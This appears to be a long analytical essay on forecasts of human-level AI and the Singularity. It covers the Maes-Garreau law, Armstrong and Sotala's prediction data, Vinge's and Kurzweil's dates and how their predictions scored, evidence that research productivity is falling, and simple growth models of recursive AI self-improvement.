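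AI Impacts tested the law in another way. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should predict it in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20 or 25. Age and the predicted wait should therefore have a strong negative correlation, but the correlation in the data is −0.017, which means that age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the wait. A few people may still follow the law without affecting the average much.

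Maes's result may also have been right about uploading. AI Impacts thinks wishful timing is more plausible for uploading than for human-level AI, because uploading could save a person from death directly, whereas human-level AI could arrive without extending anyone's life. Kelly's own small search for predictions of the Singularity supported only the weaker claim that many people expect it within their lifetimes. If people predict the Singularity in twenty years, most of those under sixty will expect to live to see it, whatever their motives.

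### Early and late predictions

AI Impacts reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65 after removing survey results, duplicates, repeats and entries that weren't about general AI, and adding a few missing predictions. It replaced Armstrong's single year for each prediction with the first year in which the statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

Predictions from before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. For any number of years, the share of people expecting AI by then differed between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. Six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six were for less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole collection. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, the chance of this would be (½)⁶, or 1.6%. Respondents to the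 1972 survey were less optimistic, with a median of about 50 years, although the survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50. So the early optimism may have been limited to people who published dates, rather than shared by the whole field.

The similarity between periods hides large differences between groups. AI Impacts gives these median dates:

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Predictions from 2000 onwards |
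|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 |
| Everyone | 2024 | 2042 |

The futurists' median hardly moved, so the time left until their predicted date shrank as the years passed. The AI researchers' median moved 63 years. Muehlhauser counts five predictions by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971, so most of the seven early researchers probably wrote in the 1960s. If so, that shift took a little over 40 years, a pooled drift rate of about 1.5. These numbers are very rough because each group was small and each period included different people. But they suggest that whether the date seemed to recede depended partly on who was making the prediction.

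In predictions made after 2000, the median date from people working on AGI was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. The groups may differ because AGI researchers know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Surveys also tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, although about half of the surveys that AI Impacts compared showed no clear difference.

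Most of these forecasters also came from a few social circles. Muehlhauser groups 46 of the 65 into three sets: 5 of the earliest AI scientists, 18 members of a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the futurists wrote on the same mailing lists, and one of them co-founded the institute that commissioned the search. The collection therefore provides much less evidence than 65 independent opinions would.

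### What the failed predictions show

By 2012, 15 of the original 95 predictions had failed. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions looked much like the whole collection in how far ahead they placed human-level AI, and inferred that recent predictions might contain the same errors.

AI Impacts rejects this inference because short-term predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 people split their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By 2012, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, a third are 20-year and a sixth are 30-year. The failed predictions are therefore shorter-term on average than the full set, even though people made the same mix of predictions each decade.

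So if the failures match the full set, the later predictions must include fewer long distances than the earlier ones did. AI Impacts' direct comparison of periods is a better test. It gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's worry, since people after 2000 chose much the same distances as people before then, but it can't test whether those distances were wrong.

### How other technology forecasts have scored

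AI might be unusually hard to predict, so long-range forecasts of other technologies are a useful comparison. Few people have scored these, and the results range from dismal to impressive. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, review several earlier studies before adding their own. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that each named a year for a technological event. Albright (2002) scored a list of innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 would arrive by 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 predictions about mental health care from 1981. Kott and Perconti's own study used 81 statements about ground warfare technology in 2020, drawn from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel.

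| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | event close to the predicted year | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | event close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Albright | 33 | innovation judged correct for 2000 | about 80% in computers and communication, under 50% elsewhere |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | scenario happened or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
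| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | technology available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the studies defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, this means between late 2012 and early 2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as wrong, but Kott and Perconti would count it as correct, because they asked only whether the technology was available by 2020. They also accepted a tested prototype in any technologically developed country, whether or not an army used it. Their method is a sensible way to judge whether research managers were backing the right technologies, but it doesn't test whether forecasters can predict dates.

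The choice of forecasts also affects the scores. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed the caveats from the rest. Some of the remaining forecasts described equipment only slightly more advanced than that of the 1990s, such as a drone carrying a laser designator. A few said that something would *not* exist, which is often easier to get right. In Parente and Anderson-Parente's study, half of the scenarios were supposed to happen and half were not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. None of these scores includes technologies that arrived without anyone on the list predicting them.

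Who grades the predictions also matters. Kott and Perconti used ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army, each of whom assessed only statements within their own expertise. Where the graders disagreed, the final score usually followed the prevailing view instead of the average, with extra weight for those who knew the field best. This is better than letting forecasters grade themselves. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them turned out to be very inaccurate. Even careful graders can reach opposite verdicts on a vague prediction. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, Turing's fifty-year forecast had until 2015 to come true, so the verdict depends on whether the 2014 program really passed his test.

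Some subjects are also easier to forecast than others. Kott and Perconti's statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright found a similar advantage for computing and suggested that this was because the steady fall in costs and rise in capability were already visible in 1967. The advantage may not extend to AI, even though AI runs on computers. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that takes "grind" and progress that takes "insight". Forecasters can predict faster chips fairly well because the work is steady, but it is hard to predict when someone will have a new idea. Many people in the collection predicted that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power, often without showing that no new ideas were needed.

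*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) also reports that short-term technology forecasts do better than long-term ones, and that quantitative forecasts do better than qualitative ones. A prediction of human-level AI in twenty years is both long-term and qualitative. Fye and colleagues' 14% is therefore probably the most relevant score, because their rule tests the predicted date itself. However, their forecasts covered many technologies less ambitious than human-level AI.

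No one can fully score Armstrong and Sotala's collection yet, because its median predicted date was 2030 and about half of the predictions cannot fail before then. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away would be right if it arrived between 2024 and 2036.

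## Vinge's window and Kurzweil's fixed dates

Armstrong and Sotala's collection shows little about how any one person's date moves, but the two best-known forecasters of the Singularity repeated the same dates for years, so their drift rate is zero. Vernor Vinge gave a window from 2005 to 2030. Ray Kurzweil gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

### Vinge's window

At a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, Vinge (1993) added that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

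Vinge was predicting the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Faster technological progress without it wouldn't fulfil his prediction. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain.

Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power, which would happen between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machine minds would probably arrive only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

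He also said that if the Singularity failed to arrive, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complicated chips. Something a little like this happened in the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds stopped rising. But the main cause was heat, and total computing power kept growing as engineers ran more processors in parallel.

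When friends asked in 2010 whether the Singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, answered that he still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and kept the same window. That was reasonable, but a median date can move later while the window stays the same. Suppose "surprised" meant that he gave 5% to dates before 2005, 5% to dates after 2030, and spread the other 90% evenly between them. His median in 1993 was then the start of 2018. If he learned only that the event hadn't happened, his median would have moved to mid-2021 by the 2010 talk. By the end of 2026 it would be in late 2029, and the chance of a date after 2030 would have risen from 5% to 27%.

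Vinge died in 2024. AI systems now outdo people at many intellectual tasks, but the runaway he described hasn't happened, and the window has four years left.

### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He has also made a narrower bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, according to Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving*. The terms require two-hour interviews, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations doesn't settle the bet.

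Kurzweil gets his dates by extending a trend in computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth was faster than exponential because the doubling time was shrinking.

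Kurzweil next estimates the computing power needed to reproduce all the brain's regions. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) puts it at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second and uses the higher figure to be conservative. He then uses the trend to find the year in which $1,000 buys that much, which *Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) puts at around 2020.

The predicted date depends much more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A hundredfold error in that estimate is between six and seven doublings, so it moves the date by about seven years if computer speed doubles every year, or 13 if it doubles every two.

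A mind needs software as well as hardware, so Kurzweil allowed until 2029 for the software. He expected researchers to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions and then copy them into computers. He thought this feasible because the genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

The 2045 date comes from following the same curve further. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calculated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If a trillion dollars a year were spent on computers, the machines added each year would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Getting from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. With a doubling every year,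 the date would be 2053, and with one every two years it would be 2086.

Kurzweil knew that no single technology could keep this up, and wrote in 2001 that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would end no later than 2019. He argues that new technologies take over. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next. When one technology nears its limits, he argues, engineers have a strong reason to find another. This has happened four times, which is some evidence that it will happen again, but having a strong reason to look for a replacement doesn't ensure that they will find one in time.

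In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu says that the apparent acceleration in Kurzweil's later chart of transistor sizes depended heavily on one old data point from before silicon chips. Anyone who talked to semiconductor engineers at the time would have learned that they expected the unusually fast progress to be temporary.

The hardware did fall behind. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and performed about 1.1 × 10¹³. The desktop was more than a thousand times too slow, which puts it about ten years behind if speed doubles every year, or twenty if it doubles every two years. But it was only about nine times slower than his lowest estimate for the brain.

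### Kelly's objection

Kurzweil also published a chart of major events in the history of life and technology. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line running towards the present.

Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that a chart like this always puts the takeoff at the time it is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have suggested that the Singularity was happening then. Below are two invented lists, with rounded dates, that people drawing such charts might have used.

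| Years before the chart | List made in 1800 | List made in 2000 | Wait until the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | farming | farming | 9,000 years |
| 1,000 | gunpowder | paper money | 900 years |
| 100 | steam pump | aeroplane | 90 years |
| 10 | optical telegraph | World Wide Web | |

Each wait between events is nine-tenths of the time remaining before the chart's date, so the two charts are identical. If the line continues, the next events come one year before that date, then a tenth of a year, then a hundredth, with infinitely many before the date itself. Each chart therefore puts the singularity at the date it was drawn, 1800 for the first and 2000 for the second.

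This happens because people remember recent inventions better and think them more important. An optical telegraph seemed momentous in 1800, but few people would put it on a list of milestones today. Kurzweil found the same trend in milestones chosen by fifteen different sources, but if they were all looking back from roughly the same time, they probably shared this bias and so weren't independent.

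Kelly wrongly says that exponential growth gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic; the time axis must be linear. The line in the events chart comes from measuring time backwards from the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the same point, describing the chart as a countdown to the present rather than an exponential trend.

The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the chart, which stopped about thirty years before the present, and found that it implied the Singularity should be happening right then. Kurzweil replied that the extension was "utterly invalid". He argued that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear, and only after checking that some technology can sustain the trend. The events chart, he said, was meant only to show that change had accelerated.

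He also said that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, not a point of infinity. A smooth exponential can still have sudden consequences. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the world.

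I think Kelly's objection means that the events chart can't be used to predict a date, or even to show acceleration unless someone first fixes a rule for choosing events. The objection also defeats any argument based on how steep a curve looks. In 2001 Kurzweil had described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but an exponential has no such phase. Kelly includes drawings by Philip Winston in which the steep part of a curve flattens out once the chart extends ten years further.

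The computing trend survives because its time axis uses calendar years and its target is a fixed number. As long as the trend holds, the predicted date when $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second is the same in 1990 as in 2010. The target for 2045 is also fixed, though somewhat arbitrary. Nothing special happens at a billionfold, and choosing a millionfold would make the date seven or eight years earlier.

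### How the 1999 predictions turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two of those years have passed, so people have been able to check well over two hundred of its predictions. Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade both sets, and *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports a separate grading of the 2009 set on the volunteering website Youtopia. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the share of the 2019 predictions that received each grade.

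| Year predicted | Graded by | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| 2009 | Armstrong's 9 volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers couldn't decide on the remaining statements. For 2019, they marked 52% of statements as plainly false and 12% as plainly true. Luu scored Kurzweil at 7% on a different list of predictions, taken from Wikipedia.

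Kurzweil's 86% includes 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because they were only a few years off. He also interpreted his own wording generously. He had predicted that eyeglass displays would project images into people's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some such displays existed. Armstrong's volunteers were also lenient about timing, since they could accept a 2009 prediction that had come true by 2011, but they still gave him half the score he gave himself.

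The statements were sometimes hard to grade. One sentence about intelligent roads was split into two predictions. A volunteer marked the first false and the second, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, true. Another statement, about employees' own learning, led someone to ask "What is Kurzweil talking about?" in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. There is also no baseline, though Armstrong strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have done a lot worse.

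All 34 volunteers who graded the 2019 set agreed completely on five statements, all false, about three-dimensional phone calls and virtual touch. Statements about software did better, though some came true late. Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, but the first popular apps appeared only that year and took much of the next decade to become good. A reader who returned to the list in 2020 thought automatic transcription and translation in ordinary conversation had become practical only in the previous few years. Kurzweil also expected people to be starting relationships with "automated personalities" by 2019, which was barely true then but is plainly true now that many people use chatbots as companions. Remote classes and meetings became the norm in 2020, a year later than Kurzweil predicted, but because of a pandemic.

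Another reader of the 2019 results suggested two ways Kurzweil might be basically right but early. He might be ten years too optimistic, so that most of the 2019 predictions should be true in 2029. Or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, so that they should be true in 2039. His 1999 forecast for human-level AI would move to 2039 if corrected for the first error and to 2059 if corrected for the second.

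Kurzweil has made neither correction. A forecaster who keeps his final date when the earlier steps arrive late must believe that the remaining steps will go faster than he used to think. The passage of time should also have moved Kurzweil's date. If his forecast was a bell curve centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of five years, reaching the end of 2026 without the predicted event would by itself have moved the median to about 2031. To keep it at 2029, he needed enough good news to bring it forward by about two years. Recent progress in AI could easily have provided that, but he was just as sure of the date before that progress.

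One of Kurzweil's dates did move. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that they could live indefinitely. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029. The date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, a drift rate of 1.2. It seems to have stopped receding, because Kurzweil gave 2029 again in 2024, although Luu says he keeps pushing it back by more than a year per year. Kurzweil also said in 2009 that technology would restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which didn't happen.

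### Allen's argument about software

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045 because the software wouldn't be ready. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it.

- Scientists could understand the brain in detail. Allen thought this would need a massive acceleration in brain science, which he considered unlikely because of a "complexity break": the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.
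- They could copy a brain from scans. But a scan doesn't show how each part behaves, so this needs much of the same understanding.
- Programmers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that AI research was far from this, that it wasn't improving exponentially and that it faced a complexity break of its own.

AI Impacts objects that Allen never measures how much progress is still needed or how fast it is being made, so slow progress might still be enough to reach the Singularity by 2045.

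The language models of the 2020s came by the third route, for which Allen saw little hope. Their developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without needing a detailed understanding of the brain, and much of the improvement came from more data and computing power. Allen had treated hardware and software as separate problems, with fast progress on one doing little for the other. Training weakens that distinction because it uses computing power to produce abilities that nobody has to program by hand.

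Allen was much closer than Kurzweil to the truth about brain science. In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles of all the brain's regions within about twenty years, and they are nowhere near doing so. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about how it would be achieved, although he said that copying the brain was not the only source of intelligent software. Allen's own prediction could still prove wrong by 2045.

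## Whether research in general is yielding less

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, thought technological progress was slowing down, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil assumed it was speeding up. A philosopher of science born in 1956, he believed he had seen less technological progress than his parents and far less than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and child mortality in industrialised countries fall by 80%. If he is right, anyone who dates the Singularity by extending an older, faster trend will predict it too early and have to keep postponing the date.

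Memory is a poor way to measure progress, though. One reader commented that he had shared Nordmann's impression until he tried to list what had changed since about 1957. His list included heart pacemakers, MRI scanners, container shipping and email. Many inventions from the grandmother's time took decades to reach most homes, so someone writing in 2008 would probably underrate the newest inventions.

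Nordmann also objected to extending trends without asking what limits them. Brain implants let people send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts inferred that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann argued that users had to concentrate hard on every bit, and that removing this limit would take much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes. The links did not become as fast as speech by 2020, but in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reached 62 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of conversation, by training a neural network on the brain signals of a person trying to speak. They overcame the limit without most of the knowledge Nordmann had thought necessary.

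### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, had already tried to measure the slowdown in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873 and falls below the best rate of the Dark Ages, three events a year per billion people, in 2024.

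Huebner then multiplied the fitted rate by population and added up the results over all time. He called the total the economic limit of technology, and calculated that humanity had reached 85% of it by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. But this limit comes from his choice of a modified bell curve, which has a finite area underneath it and so would have produced a limit from almost any data. A constant rate per person would never produce one. Huebner did show that the bell curve fits better than exponential growth, but other curves are possible.

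Dividing by population matters even more. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) gives Huebner's current rate as seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. Because the population grew from about 0.55 billion in 1600 to 6.5 billion in 2005, the total rose from roughly 4 developments a year to 45. Huebner accepts that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. The total is the better figure for dating a Singularity, because people can use an invention no matter how many others are alive.

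Reason (2005) calls the list of innovations subjective. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) discusses the claim that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's people. That share could shrink without anyone becoming less inventive, because population grew fastest in countries where few people had the chance to do research.

Huebner tried to avoid that problem by also counting patents granted to US residents per head, a rate that peaked in 1916. According to Reason, the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it was well past the peak, as US residents received about 167,000 patents that year, or roughly 510 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 per million in 1916. His second measure therefore no longer supports his argument, though the rise doesn't prove that invention has recovered, because companies also file patents for legal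 and commercial reasons.

John Smart, who ran a foundation for studying accelerating change, accepted the numbers. But he told the reporter whose article Arthur reprinted that innovation only seems to be slowing because it is passing from people to machines. His idea is hard to test, since a list of human inventions would look the same whether innovation was slowing down or speeding up in machines. A review quoted in the forum post *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggests another explanation, that people lose interest in new technology as it satisfies their needs.

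### The same growth from more researchers

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with the effort behind it instead of with population. Their starting point is an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so a laboratory that buys expensive equipment counts as employing more people.

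Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity, measured as growth per unit of research, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and by 3.5% a year for new drugs. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one in 2006. For the whole US economy, the number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Productivity fell by more than the number of researchers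 rose because economic growth also slowed.

The whole-economy result is ambiguous by itself. If the numbers of products and researchers both double, each product can improve as fast as before, but research productivity will seem to have halved. Bloom and colleagues studied single crops, diseases and chips to rule this out. The medical cases have a different weakness. Thorstad cites Jack Scannell and colleagues, who found that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. But Scannell and colleagues attributed part of that fall to more cautious regulators, who could reduce the number of approvals even if ideas were no scarcer.

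Clancy's review, which shares the title *Are ideas getting harder to find?* with the original paper, finds considerable agreement about the data, but only when people measure progress in a particular way. Bloom and colleagues measure it in percentages. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold and research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors at the end of that period as at the start. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity in the whole economy grows by steady amounts instead of steady percentages, in which case its growth rate would fall even if research worked as well as ever. But with 23 times as many researchers producing those steady amounts, each one is still adding much less.

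More recently, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Teresa Fort and colleagues, 2025) tracked US firms and their patents over 46 years. It found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable, while the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents had fallen. If so, the economy may have slowed for reasons other than research yielding less. That conclusion depends on patents being a fair count of ideas, which the record since 1999 gives some reason to doubt, and it doesn't affect the result for chips.

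### Disruptive papers and patents

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) used citations to look for a slowdown in research. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, they scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index of disruptiveness from −1 to 1. The index is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on.

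To calculate the index for one paper, take every later paper that cites it, its references or both, usually within five years. Count those that cite only the paper (i), those that cite the paper and at least one of its references (j), and those that cite only its references (k). The index is

(i − j)/(i + j + k).

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

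The average disruptiveness of papers fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. For patents, it fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same, but the average fell as the number of other papers grew. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* misread this finding as a claim that innovation had dropped by at least 90%.

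The average may also have fallen because of how databases record references. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing references explain most of the decline. If the database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to them, so j and k are both zero and the index is 1, the highest possible score. Older papers are more likely to have no recorded references. Suppose every paper really scores 0.02, but 5% of old papers and 1% of new ones have no recorded references. The old average would be 0.069 and the new one 0.030, an apparent fall of more than half.

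Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a similar problem with patents in the same year. The original analysis left out references to patents from before 1976, which made early patents look more disruptive. Restoring those references makes the decline much smaller. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, so later authors are more likely to cite both a paper and something it built on. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a clear decline remains in their critics' own dataset after removing the papers without references. So some of the decline is probably real, but the original estimate of its size isn't reliable. Bloom and colleagues have stronger evidence, because transistor counts and crop yields don't depend on citation habits.

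### When falling productivity still allows an explosion

If people do all the research and their numbers stop growing, falling research productivity slows progress. AI could prevent this if, as in Alexander's account, the supply of AI systems doing research grew faster than new ideas became harder to find.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort. A standard model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, says

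growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. It gives the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research effort eventually yields, so an explosion requires a return above 1.

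The table compares three returns, all with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year.

| Doublings of A | Return of 2 | Return of 1 | Return of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |
| infinitely many | 3.4 years | never | never |

With a return of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity in under three and a half years. With a return of ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

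Research productivity falls in all three columns. With a return of 2, it falls 32-fold over the first ten doublings, compared with the 18-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found for chips over more than twenty doublings. The explosion still happens because research effort rises a thousandfold in the same time. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion.

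Moore's law is an even stronger example. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled 4.2 times, a return of about 5 doublings for each doubling of research. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of only about a third. Yet research productivity fell faster for chips, at 7% a year against 5%, because chips improved so quickly. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research going into chips, the result would have been an explosion. But designing better chips took people, money and factories, and faster computers supplied only a small part of what was needed.

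### Thorstad's argument and the replies to it

Thorstad argues against a sustained explosion that takes AI several orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. AI researchers would run out of easy ideas just as people do, he argues, so even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but it isn't enough to make his case, because the table shows that the number of researchers is growing too.

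Bostrom had supposed that a roughly constant design effort doubled the power of computers every 18 months. On that assumption, once machines do the designing, their power H grows at a rate proportional to H², so H reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, but the correction is smaller than that figure might suggest. With a return of 5, β is about 0.2, so the growth rate is proportional to H^1.8 instead of H², and any exponent above 1 still gives an explosion.

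His argument therefore depends more on his other claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad says that if intelligence grew in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

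One problem with this is that a linear gain may be a large one, depending on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Another is that research effort can grow without any single AI becoming more intelligent, because more efficient software lets a company run more copies. But a million copies of a mediocre researcher might still achieve little, and nobody has measured how far having more researchers can make up for a lack of talent.

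His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, chips and electricity. That would prevent an explosion in his sense but still allow a tenfold acceleration, and many people would call a decade of progress in a year a Singularity.

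The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent systems will always be at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but designed something vastly better than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The objection seems right, and it also applies to any returns researchers measure today.

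### Estimates for AI software

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for the fact that AI does only part of the research so far. They ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model this requires

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

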